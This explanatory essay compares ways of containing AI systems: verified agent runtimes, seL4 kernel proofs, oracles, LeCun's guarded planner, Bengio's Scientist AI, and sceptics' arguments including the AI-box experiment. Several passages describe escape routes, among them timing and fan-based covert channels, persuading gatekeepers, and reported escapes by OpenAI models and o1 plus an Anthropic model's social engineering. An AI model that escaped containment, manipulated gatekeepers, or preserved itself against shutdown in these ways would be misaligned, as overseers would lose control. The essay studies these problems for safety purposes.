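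One of those accepted specifications contained a rule that restricted nothing. The document agent was supposed to read only documents on an approved list, but the template for the safety rules had entries only for files and tools. The model that could not see the code treated each document as a tool, so its rule did restrict the agent. The model that could see the code left the list of tool calls empty because documents did not fit the template. Its rule required approval for every tool call on that list. Because the list was always empty, any program would satisfy the rule, no matter which documents it read. Moon and Varshney found the problem by comparing the two versions, and they propose also checking that each rule applies to something that can happen.

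The trial shows that the method works on a small program, but not how well it would work on a commercial framework with dozens of action types. The deployed version also depends on unproved parts, including the compiler that turns Dafny into Python and the code that turns the model's text into an Action. When Moon and Varshney tested the finished program with a mix of permitted and forbidden requests, it recorded only permitted events, but they report no trial against a capable attacker.

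### What the seL4 proofs cover

A verified runtime still sits on an operating system, and a flaw in that system's kernel can defeat every protection above it. The best-known answer is seL4, a microkernel (a kernel that does only the most basic jobs, such as keeping programs' memory apart and passing messages between them). *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) puts its size at about 10,000 lines of code; Linux has many millions. The paper also reports an experiment with AI agents running on seL4.

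The seL4 kernel has several proofs that support one another. The proof of functional correctness, completed in 2009, shows that the kernel's C code does exactly what its specification states. A further proof connects the C code to the machine code that the processor runs, so users need not trust the compiler. Three security proofs show that the specification isolates programs from one another. Without authorisation, a program cannot change another's data, interfere with its access to resources, or learn its information. Another proof covers the tool that sets up each program's permissions when the system starts. Not every version of seL4 has all of these proofs, so a buyer has to check which ones apply to a given processor and configuration.

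In more than 15 years of use, seL4's developers have found no functional defects in the verified code. They have found small defects in every kind of code that the proofs left out, including start-up code, and defects in unverified versions of the kernel, such as the one for multicore processors. This contrast is better evidence than a clean record alone, because the verified and unverified parts belong to the same project and have been used together. Ammann cites a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attack by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

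seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the proofs leave out, including about 340 lines of low-level assembly code on Arm processors and about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel. The proofs also assume that the hardware matches its formal description and that nobody has tampered with it, so they don't cover a faulty chip or a cosmic ray that changes a value in memory.

The proofs also assume that any devices able to write to memory without going through the processor are absent or behave correctly. This matters particularly for AI because GPUs are such devices. The existing proofs could fairly directly support a boundary around the programs that an agent runs on an ordinary processor, but a boundary around the model itself would need further proofs, or hardware protection, for the GPU and its driver.

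The most important exclusion from the confidentiality proof is timing. The proof covers every path by which one program could pass information to another through the kernel's own storage, but not signals in how long operations take. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) gives the basic case, which involves the cache, the processor's store of recently used data. When two programs share a cache, one can notice which of its own reads have become slower and infer which part of memory the other has used, without either program breaking any rule about memory access. The Guillotine design would deal with this leak by giving the AI and its supervisor separate cores.

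Lampson doubted in 1973 that any rigorous method could find every leak in a moderately complex system. The seL4 proof does this for one class of leak in one small kernel, but it does not cover the timing signals he also described. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* reports that work is under way to verify defences against timing channels and to extend the proofs to systems with several cores.

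### The specification problem

Proving that software follows a rule gives no protection if the rule is wrong. Better proving tools cannot remove this specification problem, because people have to specify what they want and can leave things out. The empty rule in the PocketFlow trial is an extreme case. The trial's limit on file access is a less obvious one. The proof shows that the name of every file the agent reads begins with the name of the permitted folder, but it doesn't cover how the operating system interprets names, which determines whether each file is actually inside that folder.

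A different problem arises when an approved tool is too broad. A programmer may want to give a coding agent a shell, a tool that runs any command the agent types. A verified runtime can guarantee that the agent calls only approved tools, and the shell can be one of them. But a single call to the shell can read files, delete them or contact a server, so the guarantee limits very little. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that a general-purpose shell reduces their guarantee to whatever the shell itself enforces. A designer could replace the shell with a list of narrow actions, such as running the shop's tests or installing a named package, but the agent could then do less.

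Some harms cannot be expressed in a rule about actions. The shop's runtime can enforce a spending limit because it can read amounts and totals, but it cannot determine whether an email to a supplier is honest. Moon and Varshney therefore place truthfulness, deception and manipulation outside their method. Alhindi gives an example from an accounts office, where a verified kernel can make sure that only the approval agent approves payments but won't detect when that agent approves a false invoice. Such proofs are therefore weakest against the danger that worried Bostrom, an AI that persuades its gatekeepers to let it out.

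A permitted request can also do harm because of a flaw in another system. Alhindi describes the July 2026 escape of OpenAI's models this way. Their only way out of the test environment was a server that fetched software packages, and it had a flaw. A proof that the runtime contacted only this approved server would have remained valid throughout the escape. Proving that a program will withstand anything others send it is hard but possible, since engineers can examine the program. To prove that nothing it sends could harm anyone else, they would need a description of every system it can reach, including undiscovered flaws. For a small boundary, the practical answer is to verify the package server too and count it as part of the trusted base.

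Critics of guaranteed safe AI raise the same objection about the physical world, which may not match the mathematical description that a proof applies to. Makers of self-driving cars verify some of their software, but no car comes with a proof that it will never crash, because its sensors are imperfect and nobody can specify how every pedestrian will behave. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan for DNA machines is even harder, because proving a sequence harmless would require a precise model of what it might do in a human body. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* calls this wildly beyond the state of the art and points out that biologists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does.

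Defenders reply that engineers can design new systems for verification, so nobody needs to verify arbitrary ones. They add that physics and engineering already supply precise models of many components, and that AI will soon make the proofs easy to produce. This is a good answer for a firewall or a lock but a poor one for biology, since engineers did not design the human body and cannot replace it with a version that is easier to verify.

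Boundaries are on the easier side of this divide because their specifications concern files, network addresses and payments, which computers already represent exactly. Even *Formal Verification is Overrated* broadly supports using AI to build verified software, though it denies that this could replace other work on AI safety. The critics' arguments therefore cast more doubt on proving that an AI's effects on the world are safe than on proving that a runtime enforces a list of actions.

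One physical doubt also applies to boundaries, because a valid proof describes a particular machine and program, and a user has to know that those are the ones running. Someone who uses an AI over the internet cannot inspect the server. Ammann lists this among the programme's open problems and suggests that work on cryptographic proofs and supply-chain security could help.

### The falling cost of proofs

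For most of its history, formal verification was too expensive for almost everyone. The original verification of the seL4 microkernel took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, according to *AI could make formal verification economically viable* (2025). Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, guessed that perhaps a few hundred people in the world could write such proofs. He argued that for most software, bugs were expected to cost less than the proofs needed to eliminate them, partly because the cost of bugs falls on users rather than developers.

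Language models are changing this calculation, and they are unusually well suited to writing proofs. A model's mistake in ordinary code can go unnoticed, but a checker rejects a mistaken proof, so the mistake wastes only computing time. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein (2026) observed that people who trust their proof checkers have been happily letting language models write proofs. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* describes a system that proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark based on seL4. People had already worked out what those theorems should state, which is a large part of the labour, and a kernel's proof is complete only when every theorem in it has been proved. In the PocketFlow trial, AI models also wrote the specification, but for a far smaller program.

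Despite these savings, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) describes verified code as expensive enough to be rare in production. Cheaper proofs would help boundaries in particular, because each change to a runtime or kernel can require changes to its proof, and developers who have to wait months for an expert will be tempted to ship the unproved version.

As AI takes over the proofs, people shift their effort to the specifications. Dalrymple argued that a proof checker is harder for an AI to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover all cases. But an AI that also writes the specification can still make its task easier, deliberately or not, as the PocketFlow trial showed. Ammann's programme is therefore funding tools that show human reviewers the edge cases and hidden assumptions in a specification. A reviewer could read PocketFlow's three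 limits in a minute and notice if one were missing, but the rules for an agent allowed to install software, run it and spend money would be much longer, making omissions much harder to spot.

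## The case for an AI built without the reach or the motive to act

A proof about a runtime can establish which requests get through, but not whether an email to a supplier is honest. Some researchers would rather build an AI that has no motive to write a dishonest email, or no means of sending one. The AI's own design then limits what it does, and any boundary around it has less to block.

The leading proposals restrict AI in different ways. An oracle can only answer questions. Yann LeCun's "objective-driven" AI can act, but it first scores every plan against fixed safety terms. Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI would explain and predict without pursuing any goal.

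### Oracles that only answer questions

In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. Part of an oracle's appeal is that people can check some of its answers without trusting its motives. If it supplies the factors of a huge number, for example, anyone can multiply them together to check the result. The answers to most questions people would want to ask a superintelligence are harder to check.

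In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) describes a strict oracle that can read all the information humanity has, through a connection that carries nothing outwards, and answers each question with yes, no or a probability. People could ask it whether an infectious organism causes Alzheimer's disease, but they would have to give up robots and assistants. Russell thinks such a system would still be worth trillions of dollars, so developers might accept the restriction. At a 2018 workshop, researchers discussed what they would do if they knew that superintelligence was less than a decade away. Russell said he would try to persuade developers to build an oracle instead of a general-purpose agent, and meanwhile work on making oracles provably safe.

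The main objection is that an oracle may still gain from influencing its questioners. If its objective is to answer accurately and in reasonable time, it has a reason to break out to get more computing power, and to control its questioners so that they ask easier questions. Bostrom adds that an oracle could make the world easier to predict by making it simpler. It can act only through its answers, but a persuasive answer may be enough to do any of this.

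Bostrom suggested building several oracles with slightly different code and information, and showing people an answer only when all of them agree. Honest oracles should converge on the truth, while oracles with different hidden aims would probably tell different lies. He expected this to reduce the risk only slightly. Oracles that would all benefit from release might settle on the same misleading answer without communicating, and oracles built from similar data might share the same mistake. The comparison also works poorly for open-ended questions, which can have many different honest answers.

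Russell responds by proposing to restrict how the oracle reasons. Developers could build it as a "provably sound" logical or statistical calculator and verify mathematically that it outputs only conclusions that its information supports. If the proof's assumptions held, the oracle could not give a false or slanted answer. But some process would still have to decide which of countless possible calculations to run, and Russell concedes that this process would have an incentive to acquire computing power and to preserve itself.

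The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had made a similar point earlier, in a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 15*, another summary from the reading group on Bostrom's book. In his view, an oracle needs goals to decide how to think, since it must choose what to learn and pick one answer from a vast number of possibilities. People overlook this because answering a question feels effortless to them. The argument shows that a good oracle must steer its own thinking, but not that it must also care about events outside it. The later designs try to separate steering thought from caring about outside events.

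### Rewarding answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, tried to remove the oracle's incentive to escape. They assumed a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, escape would earn it the highest possible reward, and at least one answer would get it released. Under those assumptions, an ordinary oracle always gives such an answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's "counterfactual oracle" earns rewards only for answers that nobody reads. After each question, a random event with a small probability decides whether to hide the answer. Usually the answer stays visible, and the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone reads it. In the rare hidden cases, which they call erasures, an automatic system later scores the answer against what happened in the world. The oracle has no advance information about which case applies, so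 it earns the most reward by always answering as if nobody will read the answer.

Suppose the question asks for some number F, such as a company's profit next quarter, and the oracle answers *o*. The reward is

R = I × S(F, o), with S(F, o) = −(F − o)²

where I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise. Write μ for the average value of F when nobody reads the answer, and σ² for its variance. The expected score in an erasure is then

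−σ² − (μ − o)²

The oracle can't affect μ or σ², because an unread answer changes nothing. The best it can do is make the last term zero by answering *o* = μ, its honest estimate of what would happen if it had said nothing.

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the difference by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. If the prediction stayed hidden, a company earned a fixed amount. If it became public, investors and customers reacted, and the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of whatever the oracle had predicted. For a company that would earn 6 if the prediction stayed hidden, the counterfactual oracle learns to predict 6. Once people have read this, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. An oracle rewarded for being right about the actual outcome would score better by predicting 10.5, because publishing that prediction would cause the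 company to earn 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

In training, the network's error on hidden answers fell to zero while its error on public ones did not. Errors in public answers are a defect for some purposes but desirable in warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks about future risks hopes people will act on the answer and make it false. It also proposes a variant where the erasures happen only in the world model the oracle uses for planning, so nobody has to throw away real answers. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) uses a causal diagram to reach the same conclusion about incentives. The actual state of the world no longer affects the reward, so the oracle gains nothing by changing it.

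The design restricts what people can ask. A question about whether a medical treatment works is useful only if someone carries out the trial after an erasure, with nobody having read the prediction. People also cannot ask a second oracle the same question when the first answer is erased, because the first oracle might anticipate this and predict a world in which they do get an answer. The design's safety also depends on the automatic scorer resisting manipulation.

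The argument also assumes that the oracle maximises its reward, but a trained neural network may have picked up other aims during training. The experiment can't test this assumption, because a network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons can't form a plan to escape.

### LeCun's planner with built-in guardrails

LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, set out a different design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). His system acts in the world, but only by way of a plan that it has scored first. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* counts six modules, and the slides of a talk by LeCun (2023) give the function of each:

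- Perception estimates the current state of the world.
- The world model predicts future states.
- The cost module computes a number, which LeCun calls "discomfort", for each predicted state. One part of it, the intrinsic cost, is fixed. Another part, the critic, learns to predict future costs.
- The actor searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost.
- Short-term memory stores states and their costs.
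- The configurator sets up the other modules for the task at hand.

To choose a plan, the actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts where it leads, and the cost module scores the result. Every module is differentiable, so the system can calculate how a small change in the input would change the output. The actor can work backwards from the score, adjust the proposed actions to lower it, and repeat until it finds no further improvement. The guardrails are fixed terms in the cost, which neither training nor a user's request can alter.

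Suppose a robot in the online shop's warehouse has to take a parcel to the loading bay while a worker is standing in the main aisle. The task cost is the number of seconds the delivery takes. The guardrail cost is 500 times the predicted chance that the robot comes within a metre of a person while moving fast.

| Plan | Task cost | Predicted chance | Guardrail cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
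| Drive down the main aisle | 20 | 0.30 | 150 | 170 |
| Go round by the outer aisle | 35 | 0.02 | 10 | 45 |
| Wait for the worker to leave | 60 | 0.00 | 0 | 60 |

The guardrail makes the robot go round instead of driving down the main aisle. The choice also depends on the weight. If the designers multiplied the chance by 2,000 instead of 500, going round would carry a penalty of 75 and the robot would wait. Because this kind of guardrail only penalises danger, the robot can still choose a dangerous plan if the benefit is large enough, unless the designers forbid that plan outright.

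In a later talk, LeCun (2024) listed systems that are safe "by design, not by fine-tuning" as one of his aims. Fine-tuning only makes a language model less likely to comply with a harmful request. In LeCun's system, a clever request can change the task but can't remove the guardrail terms from the sum. The configurator is a possible gap because it may adjust the cost module for each task, so it would have to be prevented from changing the guardrail terms.

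Critics have focused on what the cost terms measure. A designer can write the number 500 into the program, but the robot has to learn what a person looks like, and the guardrail relies on the learned parts. If the world model fails to recognise a worker crouching behind a trolley, it might put the chance for the main aisle at 0.01. The guardrail cost is then 5, the total is 25, and the robot drives down the aisle even though every term in the formula is intact. A planner that searches millions of plans makes this worse because it tends to pick those whose danger the model underestimates. The representations may also shift as the system keeps learning, so a term that once responded to people could gradually come to respond to something else.

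The problem gets worse as guardrails become more ambitious. LeCun hopes for systems that are kind and easy to steer as well as safe, but nobody knows how to write a fixed cost term for kindness. A reader commenting on *Yann LeCun, A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considered a term that penalises human pain. An advanced system that minimised this cost over the long run might find catastrophic ways to do so, such as putting everyone under permanent anaesthetic.

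LeCun has also argued that AIs will have no instinct for self-preservation unless someone builds one in. Russell replies that self-preservation appears as a subgoal of almost any objective, because a machine told to fetch coffee can't do so if someone has switched it off. The warehouse robot would have a small reason to avoid being switched off, since a parcel that never arrives counts as worse than one that arrives late.

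A defender can answer that guardrails need not depend on learned ideas. Designers can limit the robot's speed or the force of its arm, which simple sensors measure directly. This is a good answer for a warehouse, and industry already works in much this way. It helps less with a system that writes emails or manages money, because the harm there depends on what an action means, which no sensor detects.

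### Scientist AI

Bengio wants a system with no preferences about the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a Scientist AI with two parts. One generates theories that might explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities.

LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, divides agency into affordances (the means to act), goal-directedness and intelligence, which all come in degrees. A Scientist AI should have a great deal of intelligence and as little as possible of the other two. A machine that chooses actions needs objectives, because without them any action is as good as any other and the machine might as well produce random numbers. Russell dismissed the idea of leaving out objectives altogether for this reason. But a predictor's only standard of success is its own accuracy,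 and Bengio's group is betting that this standard is enough for intelligence.

Keeping several theories in play also makes the system cautious. Suppose the shop's coding agent wants to run an installation script. On one theory, with a probability of 90%, the script is ordinary and has a 0.1% chance of doing harm. On the other, with a probability of 10%, someone has tampered with it and the chance of harm is 60%. A system that relied on the likelier theory would report 0.1%. Averaging over both gives

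0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.6 ≈ 0.061

or about 6%, which is a good reason to stop and look.

This kind of estimate could let a Scientist AI serve as a guardrail on other systems. Weights & Biases' *Yoshua Bengio launches a non-profit 'LawZero'* describes a check that calculates the probability that an agent's proposed action will cause harm and halts the action if that probability exceeds a threshold. Such a check could serve as the detector that the Guillotine design leaves unspecified, and it could judge the meaning of an email, which a verified runtime can't. Operators would have to account for long runs when setting the threshold, because an agent that takes 1,000 independent actions, each with a 0.5% chance of harm, stays below a 1% threshold every time and still has a 99% chance of causing harm at least once.

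The hard part is training a predictor that has no agenda. Ordinary language models learn from text written by people with goals, and they learn to imitate those people, including their lies. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* notes that the language model GPT-3 could play the part of an agent well, although its developers had trained it only to predict text. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Bengio described honesty as the way to safety and said the main change needed is in the training objective.

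LawZero's design has three mechanisms for this. The first, contextualization, rewrites the training data to separate facts from opinions. A forum post that recommends a miracle cure becomes evidence that somebody recommended it, not that the cure works. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, the model learns from statements that are demonstrably true or false. Under the second, consequence invariance, training never rewards an answer for its effects on the world. This prevents self-fulfilling forecasts, as the counterfactual oracle does, and Bengio and colleagues also consider restricting the system to counterfactual questions. In the third, a creative generator proposes ideas and a neutral estimator judges them, so the part that is free to invent doesn't also decide what is true.

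In July 2026, LawZero published a mathematical safety case for the design. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents it as an answer to the danger that systems trained to imitate people and optimise outcomes become goal-directed unnoticed. Such mathematics can establish what a training objective rewards, but experiments are needed to test whether a large network trained on that objective learns anything else, as they were for the counterfactual oracle.

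### Tools and agents

Even if a pure predictor is possible, someone can turn it into an agent with a few lines of code that ask it which action to take next, in the same kind of loop that today's coding agents use.

The older debate used the word "tool" for a system that only informs. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for tools using the example of Google Maps, which scores possible routes, shows the best one, and has no reason to trick the driver. In his view, most software first calculates which action would best achieve some result. A tool then displays the calculation, while an agent carries out the action. Programmers can usually choose freely between these second steps, so he expected that they could build advanced AI as a tool, but anybody else could just as freely switch it to agent mode.

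Branwen argues that agents will replace AIs that only give advice, because agents are more useful. Someone who asks for a route ultimately wants to arrive. Requiring a human to approve each step also limits the speed of the process. If human decisions take up half the time, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the pace. Chess players who worked with computers saw their role shrink in this way. At first they chose most of the moves themselves, but as the programs improved, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and the players were left mainly with preparing openings.

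Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent. A system that chooses which examples to study can learn from far fewer of them, and one that decides how long to think can save its effort for hard cases. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, first learned to predict human moves and became superhuman only after playing against itself. Branwen adds a simple proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose to only answer questions.

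Branwen was right about the market, since companies now sell agents and users give them more access every year. His argument about intelligence is weaker as an objection to Scientist AI, because most of the choices he lists take place inside the computation or in training. AlphaGo, for example, explored a simulated board and affected nothing beyond it. A predictor could choose its own examples and decide how long to think without any power over the outside world. Some researchers also point out that prediction from fixed data still supplies most of the intelligence in modern systems, and that agency adds comparatively little.

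Powerful search may not stay harmless just because the system can't act on what it finds. The reading-group post *Superintelligence 16* discusses Bostrom's suspicion that a powerful enough search process amounts to a goal. *Tools want to become agents* argues that if someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal, the plan will probably use the most capable resource available, which is the AI itself, working as an agent. The tool can recommend this without having a goal of its own. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, argues that developers can't keep their systems docile just by wanting to, because training them to be effective makes them more driven. It cites OpenAI's model o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. That example is evidence about systems trained to complete tasks, and Bengio wants to avoid that kind of training.

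The guardrail matters so much to the proposal because Bengio's group doesn't expect everyone to give up agents. A company could keep its coding agent and let a Scientist AI veto the dangerous steps. The agent would still have its reach and any motives it had acquired, so safety would depend on the guardrail's judgement. LawZero aims for guardrails at least as capable as the models they monitor, but if Branwen is right that systems without agency will always be somewhat less intelligent, the guardrail will be weaker than the agent it checks. It might still work, since recognising a harmful plan may be easier than inventing one, but only if the agent can't learn to write harmful plans that look safe to the guardrail.

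## The case that no boundary holds against a much more capable mind

A Scientist AI that vets a stronger agent has the same difficulty as every other boundary, because something less capable has to stop something more capable. Sceptics think any boundary fails once the capability gap is wide enough. The argument below combines points from several writers.

1. A system is useful only if it affects the world, if only by telling somebody something.
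2. A mind that understands a channel to the world better than its designers did can use it in ways they never intended.
3. The designers can't list in advance the methods they don't know about, so they can't block them all.
4. One escape by such a mind may be impossible to undo.

If this argument is right, nobody should rely on a boundary to control an AI far more capable than people, but it applies much less to today's agents.

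### Useful systems have to leak

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers considered confining an AI to a simulated world whose laws prevent anything inside it from affecting the outside. He called this ideal the leakproof singularity and concluded that it was impossible, or at least pointless. People who want anything from the AI must at least watch it, and what they see can change what they do. They can also let it out, and they have reasons to, since an AI with more access might cure diseases or end poverty. An AI that understood human psychology well enough could work out what to show them to persuade them to release it.

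Chalmers therefore thought that designers would have to stop information from getting in as well. The AI shouldn't talk to people or read what they have written, and even quirks in the simulation could give it hints about its makers. Today's developers already break this condition during training, because they train language models on enormous amounts of human writing.

His argument shows that a box with no leak is useless, but not that every leak is equally dangerous. An oracle that answers twenty yes-or-no questions has 2²⁰ possible outputs, or about a million. Those answers carry about as much information as two and a half typed characters, far too little for a persuasive speech or a hidden program. But one bit is enough for a harmful lie, such as a false yes when people ask whether a drug is safe and act on the answer. Narrowing the channel removes most ways of misusing it, but people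 still have to decide whether to believe the answers.

Chalmers thought that a vastly superhuman AI would almost certainly get out if it wanted to. But with earlier systems he expected at least an initial period in which people could watch the AI safely, so he recommended building AI in virtual worlds.

### A prisoner who thinks a million times faster

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge responded to the engineer Eric Drexler, who thought that people could confine superhuman machines, examine their results and use them safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being shut in a house with only a limited data link to their masters, who think a million times more slowly than they do. He had little doubt that, over some years of their own time, the prisoners could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

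If the prisoner thinks a million times faster than the masters, and they take one minute to read a message and reply, the prisoner has the equivalent of nearly two years to plan the next one. An eight-hour shift gives the prisoner more than 900 years.

But the prisoner still gets only one reply a minute, however much a fast mind can learn from each one. Some facts, such as whether a guard is unhappy at work or a particular lock has a fault, can't be worked out by thinking alone. How much this limit protects the masters depends on what the prisoner knew at the start, and a model trained on a large share of the world's public software already has a lot of information about how software fails.

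Vinge also doubted that speed was the important part. He called a mind that is merely fast "weakly" superhuman, and asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years, would reach any human insight. He expected a "strongly" superhuman mind to differ from ours about as profoundly as ours differs from a dog's. This makes the conclusion that no boundary would hold more alarming, but it weakens the argument, because readers can imagine themselves as the fast prisoner but can't imagine what the strongly superhuman one would try.

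Drexler's plan also allowed for rules built into the machine's mind. Vinge replied that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than an unrestricted version, so competition would favour the more dangerous one. His argument is about what people would choose to build, so it could be right even if a perfect boundary were possible.

### Whether there is always a flaw to find

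The claim that a more capable mind can exploit any channel is false if taken literally. Even the most intelligent player can't beat someone who plays noughts and crosses correctly, because no winning move exists. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, accepts that people can verify and fully control a simple program that plays the game. Similarly, no codebreaker can break the one-time pad, a type of cipher, if the key is random, secret, as long as the message and never reused. Moon and Varshney's proof is similar because it covers every sequence of permitted actions, so it doesn't depend on anyone listing the attacks.

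The sceptics' best reply is that the flaw usually lies outside the part covered by the proof. One-time pads are provably unbreakable only if no page is used twice. In the 1940s Soviet officials reused some pages, and American codebreakers read part of the traffic. A verified runtime is just as exposed if an effect bypasses it or the approved package server has a flaw.

In *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy gives an example of a channel that designers might overlook. An AI that controlled its processor's cooling fan could use the fan to send hidden signals in Morse code. Removing that control might not be enough, since the AI could still speed up the fan by running hard calculations that heat the processor.

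Even so, a signal from the fan achieves nothing unless a person or device outside is monitoring for it. Lampson's untrusted program had an owner waiting for the stolen data. An AI might have no accomplice, in which case it would first have to recruit one through another channel. Covert channels are therefore a serious danger when two AIs might cooperate or an outsider wants the data, and a smaller one when a single AI runs on an isolated machine.

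Much of the dispute is about what "impossible" means. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's distinction between a mathematical proof of impossibility from stated axioms and the everyday meaning, "I can't see any way to do that." Yudkowsky wrote this while defending the idea that people could build a friendly AI. He pointed out that anyone who calls something impossible is making a claim about every approach anybody will ever think of, so a single counterexample refutes it.

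That standard should apply to boxes too. Apart from an argument from computability theory, the sceptics' case is of the everyday kind, because it rests on nobody seeing how to build a boundary with no flaw in its trusted base. Yampolskiy thinks the optimists should bear the burden of proof, because nobody has published a rigorous argument that people can control highly capable AI. He is right that they lack one, but that doesn't show that control is impossible.

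### Gaps between the components

Other critics object to the proposed designs without rejecting containment itself. Pittman, Espinoza and Crosby (2018), in *Stovepiping and Malicious Software*, reviewed the literature and worried about "stovepiping", a software engineering term for components that work side by side without being integrated or sharing information. They argued that this leaves gaps that no mechanism controls, through which an AI could leak out.

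Suppose one program guards the online shop's files and another guards its network traffic. The file guard lets the agent copy some text into a permitted folder, and the network guard lets the agent send a file from that folder to an approved server. Each step follows the rules, but neither program detects that the text came from a confidential document. The nested design of 2016 has the same problem if its layers don't share what they detect.

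Pittman and colleagues reasoned from related cases rather than testing a container. These cases included voice assistants that obey hidden commands people cannot understand and image classifiers that altered pictures can fool. They also thought the language for describing containment was too undeveloped for practical use. Their criticism supports the view that designers overlook things, but it also suggests a remedy, which is to integrate components that engineers have so far built separately. Pittman and colleagues suggested that a narrow AI might act as the overseer.

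### The AI-box experiment

Nobody can verify the person who reads an AI's output the way engineers can try to verify software. In 2002 Yudkowsky was arguing with people who were sure they would never let an AI out of its box, whatever it said. He offered to play the AI in a private text chat and to pay them if he failed to persuade them to let him out.

After two games, Yudkowsky wrote a full set of rules. One player acts as the AI and the other as the gatekeeper, who alone can release it. They talk for at least two hours. The gatekeeper has to keep talking but may be as stubborn or illogical as they like, and may drop out of character. The AI's player may lie and manipulate, but can't offer real rewards or make real threats. The AI wins only if the gatekeeper deliberately releases it, so accepting a blueprint that a real AI could obviously use to get free doesn't count. Neither player may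 reveal more than the result unless both agree.

Yudkowsky won both of the 2002 games. In *Shut up and do the impossible!* he describes three more that he played after people began to offer him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won one, lost two and stopped, because he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose. In *AI Boxing (Containment)*, Bloom and Multicore report a much longer series by another player, Justin Corwin. Tuxedage describes two wins in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, one as the AI against a gatekeeper called SoundLogic and one as the gatekeeper.

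| Player in the AI's role | Games | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2002 | 2 | He would pay $10 or $20 if he failed | Won both |
| Yudkowsky, later | 3 | Gatekeepers offered up to thousands of dollars if he succeeded | Won one, lost two |
| Corwin | 26 | No time limit, and he approached the gatekeepers himself | Won many, but not all |
| Tuxedage, against SoundLogic | 1 | The gatekeeper could not do anything else during the game | Won |

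The accounts differ on how often the AI wins. Corwin won often, but Tuxedage knew of very few wins and called them the exception. Tuxedage also reported losing one game before the match with SoundLogic and two after it. Players choose which games to write about, and a surprising defeat makes a better story, as in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*.

Yudkowsky's five games are too few to show whether people resist better when they have more money to lose, though his record hints that they might. If his three wins had fallen at random among the five games, regardless of the stakes, he would have won both low-stakes games 30% of the time. He himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

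The wins have several weaknesses as evidence against boxes. A gatekeeper who gives in loses some money but releases no AI. The early gatekeepers came from the circles that debated such questions, and may have taken strange arguments more seriously than an ordinary operator would. Yudkowsky and Tuxedage have kept their transcripts private, though a reader of Tuxedage's post saw that game's log and confirmed that the players had followed the rules. Yudkowsky says he keeps his secret because anyone who read the winning argument would say it wouldn't have worked on them. He is probably right, but the secrecy also prevents anyone from judging whether the argument would work on a professional with a duty to refuse.

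The rules also remove ordinary precautions. A gatekeeper can't consult friends, and if the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI's player can announce that the week has passed. After "a fair bit of thought", SoundLogic no longer stood by the decision to release the AI, and described it as something like a phase the conversation had brought on. A real cooling-off period might have prevented the release.

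The games the AI lost are no more reassuring. A human played the AI, with only a couple of hours to persuade one alert person who had already resolved to refuse. A much more capable AI might have months to work on a whole staff, and might never need anyone to release it knowingly. The games do show that some people who couldn't imagine being persuaded were persuaded. That is reason enough not to build a safety plan on one person's resolve, but it is not enough to estimate how often a gatekeeper would fail.

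Yudkowsky suggested a version in which the AI would have to convince a majority of a committee of gatekeepers, but left it to others to run. That version would be the most useful for judging a design like Guillotine, where five of seven administrators must agree before the AI gets more freedom. An even better test would use an actual model as the AI, pay trained operators to follow a rule, and count how often they broke it.

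Real gatekeepers may not need much persuading. Claude Code's users approved nearly all its permission requests without any, so a system that asks often enough might get a bad request approved just because the user isn't paying attention. The AI-box game gave its players no chance to test this.

### Whether one failure would be final

Yampolskiy argues that people may get several attempts at controlling weaker systems but only one at controlling the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He focuses on that case because a solution to it would also cover the easier ones. When humanity's survival is at stake, he writes, "there is no such thing as partial safety." In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that failure would kill everyone.

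A year later, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, pointed to the escape of OpenAI's agents and to a similar incident in which an Anthropic model used social engineering. None of these failures was final, which is consistent with Yampolskiy's expectation that people will have chances to learn from weaker systems. It is unclear whether those lessons will still apply to a system that understands the repaired boundary better than the people who repaired it.

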